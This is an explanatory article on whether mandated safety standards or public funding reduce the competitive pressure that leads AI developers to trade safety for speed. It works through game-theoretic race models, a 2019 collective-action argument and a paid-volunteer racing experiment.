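# Whether shared safety standards or public funding reduce competitive pressure between AI developers

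## What competitive pressure is, and what the two remedies are meant to change

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes how some leaders of AI companies warn publicly about the risks of advanced AI, and some call for stronger regulation, while investing billions of dollars in building the technology. People in the industry usually explain this by saying that a company that slows down alone may lose its commercial lead to a rival that does not.

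Governments could respond by imposing safety requirements on every developer, so that none falls behind by being careful. They could also spend public money on safety research, computing power, or an AI project. Supporters tend to claim that such measures would both make AI development safer and make developers less eager to race. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the other.

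### Pressure as a slope

Competitive pressure is how much a developer gains, given what its rivals do, by moving a little faster or spending a little less on safety. This definition comes from Allan Dafoe, who was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argued that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners on safety. He has since described the mechanism as a curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its effort to win, with its rivals' effort held fixed. The pressure is the slope of the curve at the developer's current level of effort. If a lottery picks the winner, the curve is flat because extra effort doesn't change the odds. It is also flat for a developer so far ahead or behind that a bit more effort makes no difference.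 It can be steep between evenly matched developers.

The slope matters only if developers gain something by winning. A race is a contest in which finishing earlier raises a developer's chance of getting a prize that the others then lose. The stakes are the difference between what the winner and the losers receive. Decisiveness is how strongly a lead in speed or capability raises the chance of winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories and represents decisiveness as a single number. At zero, the winner is random and a lead makes no difference. At the value Gan uses, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states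 racing for a dangerous military technology and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Competitive pressure is easy to confuse with the speed of progress, the level of safety effort and the probability of an accident, but a policy can change one of these without changing the pressure. Speed, for instance, depends on resources as well as rivalry. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether that raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing. Safety effort can also rise while laboratories compete harder. In Gan's calculation, requiring every laboratory to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, but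 the laboratories also raise the share they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The 75 percent starting risk is a scenario assumption, so the direction of the change matters more than the figures.

### Two developers and a prize of 100

A small example shows where the pressure comes from. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast developer wins 80 percent of the time. Each Fast developer also adds 10 percentage points to the probability of an accident, which would destroy the prize for both.

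When both are Careful, each expects 50. When only one is Fast, the prize survives 90 percent of the time, so the Fast developer expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 and the Careful one expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18. When both are Fast, the prize survives 80 percent of the time, so each expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40.

| Expected payoffs (A, B) | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
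| A is Fast | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

If developer A expects B to be Careful, choosing Fast gives A 72 instead of 50. If A expects B to be Fast, choosing Fast gives A 40 instead of 18. Either way A gains 22 by choosing Fast, and B faces the same payoffs, so both choose Fast and each gets 40 when both could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

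The result depends on how much haste helps. Write *V* for the prize, *w* for the chance that Fast beats Careful, and *q* for the accident risk that each Fast developer adds. The gain from switching to Fast, whatever the rival does, is

*V* × [(1 − *q*) × *w* − ½].

This is positive only if *w* exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 percent, when *q* is 10 percent. If *w* is 80 percent, the temptation to be Fast is large. If Fast beat Careful only 55 percent of the time, the accident risk would outweigh the better odds, and two purely self-interested developers would both be Careful.

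Under the formula, a safety improvement can also intensify the race, so a fall in accident risk doesn't show that competitive pressure has eased. Suppose engineers halve the accident risk of haste, so that *q* drops to 5 percent. With both developers Fast, the probability of an accident falls from 20 percent to 10. But the gain from being Fast rises from 22 to 26, because hurrying now puts less of the prize at risk.

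Unilateral restraint means slowing down or adding safety work without assurance that rivals will do the same. In the example, it leaves the restrained developer worse off and its rival better off. If both developers are Fast and A alone switches to Careful, the accident risk halves and their combined payoff rises from 80 to 90, but A's payoff falls from 40 to 18 while B's rises from 40 to 72.

Some of the trouble comes from a safety externality, the harm from a developer's haste that falls on others and so does not enter its own calculation. The example suggests that this is not the whole problem. One could object that competition damages safety only where strangers bear the harm, since buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and manufacturers advertise it. But when A alone goes Fast, accidents lower the two developers' combined expected score by 10 points, of which 8 fall on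 A, the likely winner, and 2 on B. Making A compensate B would leave A with 70, still well above 50. Most of A's gain comes from reducing B's chance of winning, so A would be tempted to go Fast even if accidents hurt only the developer that caused them.

The table leaves out harm to the public, which could be far larger. If a developer had to pay for the accidents its own haste caused, Careful would become the better choice once an accident did more than 220 points of public damage, over twice the value of the prize. An AI disaster could well do that much damage, but few companies could pay for it. Caring about the damage may not be enough to make developers careful either. *Competitively Irresponsible (2025)* finds that recklessness can persist even when every developer values winning much less than the potential damage from a catastrophe, if the risky technology gives a strong enough competitive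 advantage.

### What a policy can act on

Five things set the strength of the temptation, and a government can try to change any of them.

One approach is to lower the stakes. Halving the prize in the example halves the gain from haste, from 22 to 11, but the gain stays positive because an accident there destroys only the prize. Narrowing the gap between what the winner and the loser receive can reduce the gain further. A second approach is to make haste less decisive. If Fast beat Careful 60 percent of the time instead of 80, the gain would shrink to 4, and below 56 percent it would become a loss. A third approach leaves the incentives alone and makes Fast unlawful.

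Another factor is the safety tax, the added expense, delay or lost performance that comes with building a system safely. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes the same distinction, since a system can lose out by being too expensive, too late or too weak, and how much each matters depends on the contest. In the two-developer example the tax is delay, and a method that let Careful developers finish nearly as early would bring *w* down towards one half. Lowering the tax can still leave products as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance, describes companies that use a safety breakthrough to build riskier and more capable systems in order to outdo their rivals. In that model, total safety rises reliably only once the safety tax is so low that companies reach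 the limit of attainable performance.

The number of rivals also matters, but its effect is less predictable. In Gan's main case, laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them and 50 percent when there are three, because each added rival is another competitor to take the prize from. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the share put into capability research can fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

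The measures under debate aim at different items on this list.

| Measure | What it consists of | What its designers hope to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated testing | A legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures, before release or during development | Permitted options: skipping the tests becomes unlawful |
| Safety floor | A minimum level of safety effort or performance that every covered developer must meet | Permitted options: the least careful choices disappear |
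| Rule on pace | A limit, binding every covered developer, on how fast capability research may go | Permitted options: speed itself |
| Grants for safety research | Public money for methods that any developer can use | Cost of safety |
| Public computing power | State-funded machines for researchers or smaller companies | Cost of safety, if reserved for safety work; number of rivals, if it helps new developers to enter |
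| Public entry | A government-funded AI project that competes with, or develops alongside, private developers | Number of rivals; stakes, if the project shares what it builds |
| Government purchasing | Contracts that reward safe systems or go to several suppliers | Stakes |
| Shared prizes | Arrangements that give the losers part of the winner's gains | Stakes |

The rules in this table limit what developers may do, while money mostly changes what they pay or stand to win. A safety floor and a rule on pace both forbid something, but a developer that meets the floor may go as fast as it likes. A testing law with no pass mark is weaker still, because a company may release a model whatever the tests find. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may sometimes support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep pace. That seems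 right for a floor, though the same firms might still feel as much need to be quick.

None of the measures directly targets decisiveness, which depends on factors such as how easily customers can switch to a model released later. Publishing every capability finding immediately would address it, since no laboratory could then get ahead. Gan analyzes that case and notes that, in practice, laboratories release findings after a delay and keep some research private.

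### The 2019 argument for collective action

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, is an early and careful case for common action. It starts from the fact that most industries compete hard without abandoning safety, which any theory of a race to the bottom has to explain. Drug companies, for example, would profit from reaching the market sooner, yet they generally don't race each other to skip trials.

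They argue that market incentives, liability law and regulation together make carelessness expensive. Customers who can judge a product's safety pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker's reputation suffers. Courts make companies compensate the people they injure. Regulators set minimum requirements and fine companies that miss them. In an established industry, these forces raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that regulators and consumers will generally accept.

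The authors argued that all three are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, and the developers themselves may not know how it will fail. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. A large enough accident would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of a fast-moving technology, and companies that disliked a national rule could move abroad. If a single system got years ahead of its competitors, its owner might gain so much so quickly that feedback from customers and courts would come too late.

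Where these incentives are weak and being first is valuable, companies face a collective action problem. All would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety. Companies can do this while still competing, as OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, also points out.

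Askell and colleagues then asked when cooperation is rational. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect, and let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. It should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Five factors that favour cooperation follow from this inequality. The illustrations come mostly from OpenAI:

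- High trust (a larger *p*). Companies can build it by disclosing how much they spend on safety or by committing publicly to a standard.
- Shared upside (a larger *a*). The more all companies gain when everyone is careful, the better the prospects.
- Low exposure (a larger *b*, so that being careful alone costs less). Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not.
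- Low advantage (a smaller *c*). A company gains nothing by departing from the USB standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices.
- Shared downside (a smaller *d*). After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since one plant's failure damages trust in all of them.

The two-developer example fits this scheme with *a* = 50, *b* = 18, *c* = 72 and *d* = 40. The right-hand side of the inequality exceeds the left by 22 at every value of *p*, so even a developer certain that its rival will be Careful prefers Fast. Reassurance, transparency and public pledges therefore achieve nothing unless they also change the payoffs. If the reward for going Fast alone falls from 72 to 45 and the other numbers stay the same, a developer prefers Careful when it is more than about 81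 percent sure that its rival will be Careful too. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate provided that the other does, so trust now matters. A penalty that looks too small to compel anyone might still work by changing the game in this way, if companies can also see what their rivals are doing.

A single-round game probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is, as the authors acknowledged. Real companies face each other repeatedly, and a company that expects later retaliation has more reason to be careful now. In other respects, the game makes agreement seem easier than it is, because real safety effort comes in degrees and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

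The premise most open to doubt is the value of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late entrants often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and presented their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI. A strong first-mover advantage makes them deploy too early, but they may also hold back to learn for free from their rivals' experiments. In some cases, the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit is also the best timing for society, but competition still makes them deploy too early.

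## Why a race can reward cutting corners on safety

Several formal models assume that being first is valuable and calculate how much safety a developer will give up for it. In most of them, rivalry can make recklessness a sensible choice for each competitor. The models differ on which competitor will be reckless and on whether adding a rival increases or reduces the danger. Much of this difference comes from their assumptions about who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it.

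### What a cut in safety buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more precaution lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

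A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity also measures the stakes, because *e* is the gap between winning and losing when the AI works. The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is large, teams differ a lot in capability and skimping seldom changes their order. If it is small, a team can overtake most of its rivals by skimping a little.

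Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

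*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent. It falls to zero if the two teams halve their enmity, and rises to 80 percent if there are five teams and enmity stays at 1. A team gains the same amount from a small cut in safety however many teams are racing. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, one in five rather than one in two, and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

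Now let each team know its own capability *x* but not the others'. It chooses

*s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. The strongest team still wins, so a serious risk of disaster requires the whole field to be weak. The probability of disaster is 1 − *nµ* ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] when *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ ÷ [(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] otherwise.

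If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety level at *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, capped at 1, which is just low enough to make overtaking not worthwhile for the runner-up. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ* ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)] when *µ* is below *e*. When *µ* is above *e*, the probability is the same expression plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ].

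For *µ* = 2, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, and complete ignorance is always the safest case. Either of the other two columns can have the higher risk, depending on the settings. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if everything is public. More teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. A bigger field is then safer because it is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk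 in this case is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

The result about ignorance comes from a model in which teams choose once, at the same moment, and cannot react to each other, so it does not support secrecy in general. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance over time and decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology advances only a limited distance in every equilibrium. If the news travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A disclosure rule could therefore raise the danger by revealing how strong a rival is, or lower it by revealing that a rival has stopped.

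### More rivals, more danger or less

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole shifts towards speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists who built the model, told the University of Chicago's school of public policy that firms take more risk as they try to outpace one another (UChicago Harris, 2026).

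The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms race even above that number. By contrast, Tan (2025) notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will delay.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe means a loss of 600 for every firm, whoever causes it. With few firms in the race, AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 20 percent, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the 20 percent risk and has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −120. Winning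 at −40 is better than that, so the firm still has reason to compete. Dziuda similarly reasoned that a firm might as well try to win, since a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

This holds only if the firm's exit does little to reduce the danger. If one firm's departure cut the risk from 20 percent to 5, that firm would expect −30 from leaving, which is better than the −40 it would expect from staying even if it were certain to win. A firm that thinks its own restraint would greatly reduce the danger therefore can't justify racing in this way.

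Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk also depends on the critical number. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms can add safety work alongside capability research. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. One plausible reason is that each firm expects its rivals to spend the additional money on speed and has to keep up. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry, even though it would slow development. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

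A company can also ease the pressure by convincingly committing to spend more on safety and move more cautiously. Its rivals may slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. In the two-developer example, speed was all or nothing, and a developer that showed restraint gave the advantage to a rival that stayed Fast. When firms can adjust their speed by degrees, a slower rival can make it worthwhile to slow down a little. The commitment still has to be believable, and rivals may doubt one that the company could quietly reverse.

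*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, each player deploys its own version of a risky technology and chooses how loosely to restrain it. A looser version is stronger, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it destroys everyone, so the loosest version sets the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, a player with looseness *x* wins with probability *x*^α divided by the sum of that term over all players, where α is the decisiveness of the contest.

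A developer that is stricter about safety than its loosest rival faces the same risk of catastrophe but has a weaker product. It gains by loosening its restraints, so in any equilibrium without randomised choices, all developers are equally strict. How strict they can remain depends only on the developer that values winning most, since it has the strongest reason to loosen its restraints further.

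Adding players beyond two makes this race safer, though. When *N* players are level, the benefit of loosening safety a little further is proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*². That is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small edge is less likely to beat a larger field. The main harm doesn't shrink in the same way, because a catastrophe is as bad for a player however many others die too. Polborn considers a case in which catastrophic risk rises in proportion to looseness and the most eager player values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. At α = 3, his formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. At α = 30, the figures are 42 and 32 percent. A lone developer would have no reason to take any of this risk, so the risk is highest with two competitors.

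These figures describe the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible, because one player's restraint protects nobody. The result about the number of players also assumes that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe, which seems reasonable if catastrophe means extinction but less so if it means a damaging scandal.

Extra competitors reduce recklessness in Polborn's model but increase it in *Racing to the Precipice*, mainly because the models differ in whose choices can cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* lets only the winner cause one, so a team that expects to lose risks little by being careless. In Polborn's model, a careless player can destroy everyone without winning anything. The shape of the contest also contributes, but more competitors would increase recklessness even in Polborn's contest if only the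 winner could cause a disaster. The benefit of a small cut in safety would then be proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*² and its harm to 1 ÷ *N*. The ratio of benefit to harm would be proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*, which rises with *N*.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to Armstrong's on this point, because firms compete to reach AGI first. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as the earlier static race with market structure added. Armstrong's assumption suits AI better if the danger lies in the first system to pass some threshold, because only the winner's precautions then matter. Polborn's fits better if any of several deployed systems could do the damage. Several companies now sell comparable models, which looks more like Polborn's contest, though a system that could rapidly improve itself would again make it a race to be first. In all three models, having rivals is more dangerous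 than having none, at least when the lone developer is otherwise the same. Gan treats it as familiar that competition leads to underinvestment in safety and tries to measure the size of the effect.

### Waiting, leading and lagging

Developers can also cut corners by releasing a system before they know whether it is safe. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose between releasing now and testing for one more period. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period. A product is unsafe with probability λ, and a firm that releases an unsafe one pays a liability *L* and then withdraws it. If one firm releases before the other, it keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half, after its rival enters.

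If testing never misses a flaw, a firm learns nothing from releasing early that it wouldn't learn from a test. The expected first-period payoff from early release is (1 − λ) − λ*L*, which Choi and colleagues assume to be negative. The only reason to release early is then the head start, which is worth the chance that both products are safe, multiplied by *k* − ½ and by the weight the firm puts on the second period.

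Suppose the technology is 55 percent likely to be unsafe, the liability equals one period's profit, both periods count equally, and the two products share all their flaws. The early release then loses an average of 0.10 of one period's profit. The table gives firm A's expected profit for three sizes of head start, and firm B faces the same payoffs.

| Market share the first mover keeps | Both release | Only A releases | Only B releases | Both wait | Firm A's best choice |
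|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.225 | Wait, whatever B does |
| 70% | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.225 | Do whatever B does |
| 80% | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.225 | Release, whatever B does |

In every row, both firms prefer both waiting to both releasing early. At 80 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma and release early anyway. At 70 percent they are in a stag hunt, where A releases early only because it expects B to. At 60 percent there is no race. A modest change in the head start therefore changes whether the firms race and why.

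The incentive to cut corners also depends on whether the products share flaws. If the flaws were independent, the 80 percent case would become a stag hunt, because it would be less common for both products to turn out safe and compete in the market, which is when a head start helps. Choi and colleagues think real AI products are likely to share flaws, since so many build on the same few foundation models.

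When tests are imperfect and the products are similar enough, each firm is tempted to wait and learn from its rival's release. Both can then wait even when they would jointly earn more by releasing. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from early release to waiting. At high enough risk, neither firm would release early even if the two coordinated. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which may be true of a faulty medical assistant but not of a disaster that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

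Making firms pay for harm removes only part of the distortion in release timing. A single firm releases at the best time for society if its liability is *D* ÷ (1 + *C*), where *D* is total harm to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers, both relative to the firm's profit. With two firms, the head start can still lead a firm to release too early, even when the liability is right.

Developers are seldom evenly matched, and on Dafoe's curve the pressure is greatest between close rivals. A preliminary model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) complicates this. In the model, two states, not companies, compete for a military or political advantage. Each gradually learns more about a technology and eventually knows enough to deploy it safely. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can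 build, which is more likely to cause a disaster.

A laggard with little chance of winning gives up. One that strongly dislikes losing to its rival (has high enmity) and has a usable technology may gamble on that technology despite the risk, because waiting may let the leader win. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a tie is safer than a gap. When enmity is moderate or the weaker technology hardly works, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and catching up raises the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams cannot wait for safety knowledge to improve, and a narrower lead always makes the front-runner less safe when capabilities are public and the lead is smaller than the enmity.

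The leader sometimes takes more risk as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which the follower always races while the leader moves a certain distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In the version of the model where danger grows in proportion to that distance, unrestrained racing is also an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

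Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one calculation with low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest version when each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because it would make the technology just safe enough to use. Further improvements would then reduce the overall chance. Higher enmity never lowers the danger, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help from the start, because the states are already willing to deploy despite the risk.

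### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as a central claim in the case for racing between states and rejects it, arguing that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed while a player compares its own options, but a government that announces a crash programme may well provoke the rival programme it feared. The objection about provoking rivals applies more strongly to governments that watch each other closely than to companies that are all racing already.

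Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, questions a different premise, that companies can do nothing except choose how many corners to cut. According to a machine-written abstract of his unpublished article *AI races*, he uses a simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them would have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

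Under the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know nothing about capability, with *e* = 0.8 and *µ* = 0.4, each choose a safety level of 0.25. Disaster then has a 75 percent probability, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.15. If one team withdrew and the other chose full safety, the team that withdrew would get 0.2, more than it could expect from racing. If they tossed a coin to decide who withdrew, each would have an expected payoff of 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements that would let teams escape the equilibrium.

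So extreme recklessness is hard to explain if companies can make and check such bargains. That condition is demanding, because the loser of the coin toss would have to stay out, nobody else could enter, and the winner would have to use its freedom from competition to be careful. At *e* = 1, withdrawing is worth nothing to the loser, who would then have an incentive to break the agreement. Ord shows that the companies have something to gain from a deal, but not whether they can reach one.

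*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument that if we don't build it, they will. It lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. That estimate can change the game, as a harmful enough accident did in the two-developer example, but a high estimate alone isn't enough to stop a race. Above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good and still race, because they expect the harm to come anyway. A developer's decision depends on how much of the danger it thinks it would remove by stopping.

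In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of risk determines which of the two games firms play. When risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. The outcome then depends heavily on how much they trust each other. In one version of the model, each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and when trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

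At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a company still gain by racing after its rivals had stopped.

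## Whether people and companies in a race behave as the models predict

In the models, competitors skimp on safety when the payoffs reward it and adjust to what their rivals do. A recent experiment tested whether people do this in a small artificial race. The evidence on companies is mixed and comes from written policies, press reports and a series of training pauses in 2026.

### A race between paid volunteers

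Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing a randomly assigned competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw the other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end.

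The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, players also got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it never hurt their rival.

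Two players who chose Safe in every round of a nine-round race would tie with 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points even in the 90 percent group, because one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent risk there. Players in every group therefore had a strong reason to be slightly less careful than their rival. In the 10 percent group, players faced hardly any dilemma, since two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

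Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to be more careful in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Participants from South Africa | Data collected between |
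|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% | November 2024 and July 2025 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% | June and July 2024 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% | August and October 2024 |

In a direct comparison, the 10 percent group chose Unsafe significantly more often than either other group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. The groups also played months apart and had very different mixes of nationalities, so it is hard to be sure that the lower risk caused the difference.

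The rival's last move seemed to matter more. In the main regressions, a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option had about a 65 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival had done so. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, that chance was about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences in recklessness between pairs.

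The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in a regression that includes each player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in one that doesn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han examined these questions after their predictions had failed, and they caution against interpreting the results as causal.

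They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When payoffs strongly influence what people copy, the simulated players tend to start Unsafe in the 60 percent group and Safe in the 90 percent group. The volunteers didn't shift in this way between the groups, and the simulation matched their behaviour best when payoffs had only a weak influence, so they were apparently less calculating than the competitors in the models.

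Every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases recklessness. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or raced for a smaller prize.

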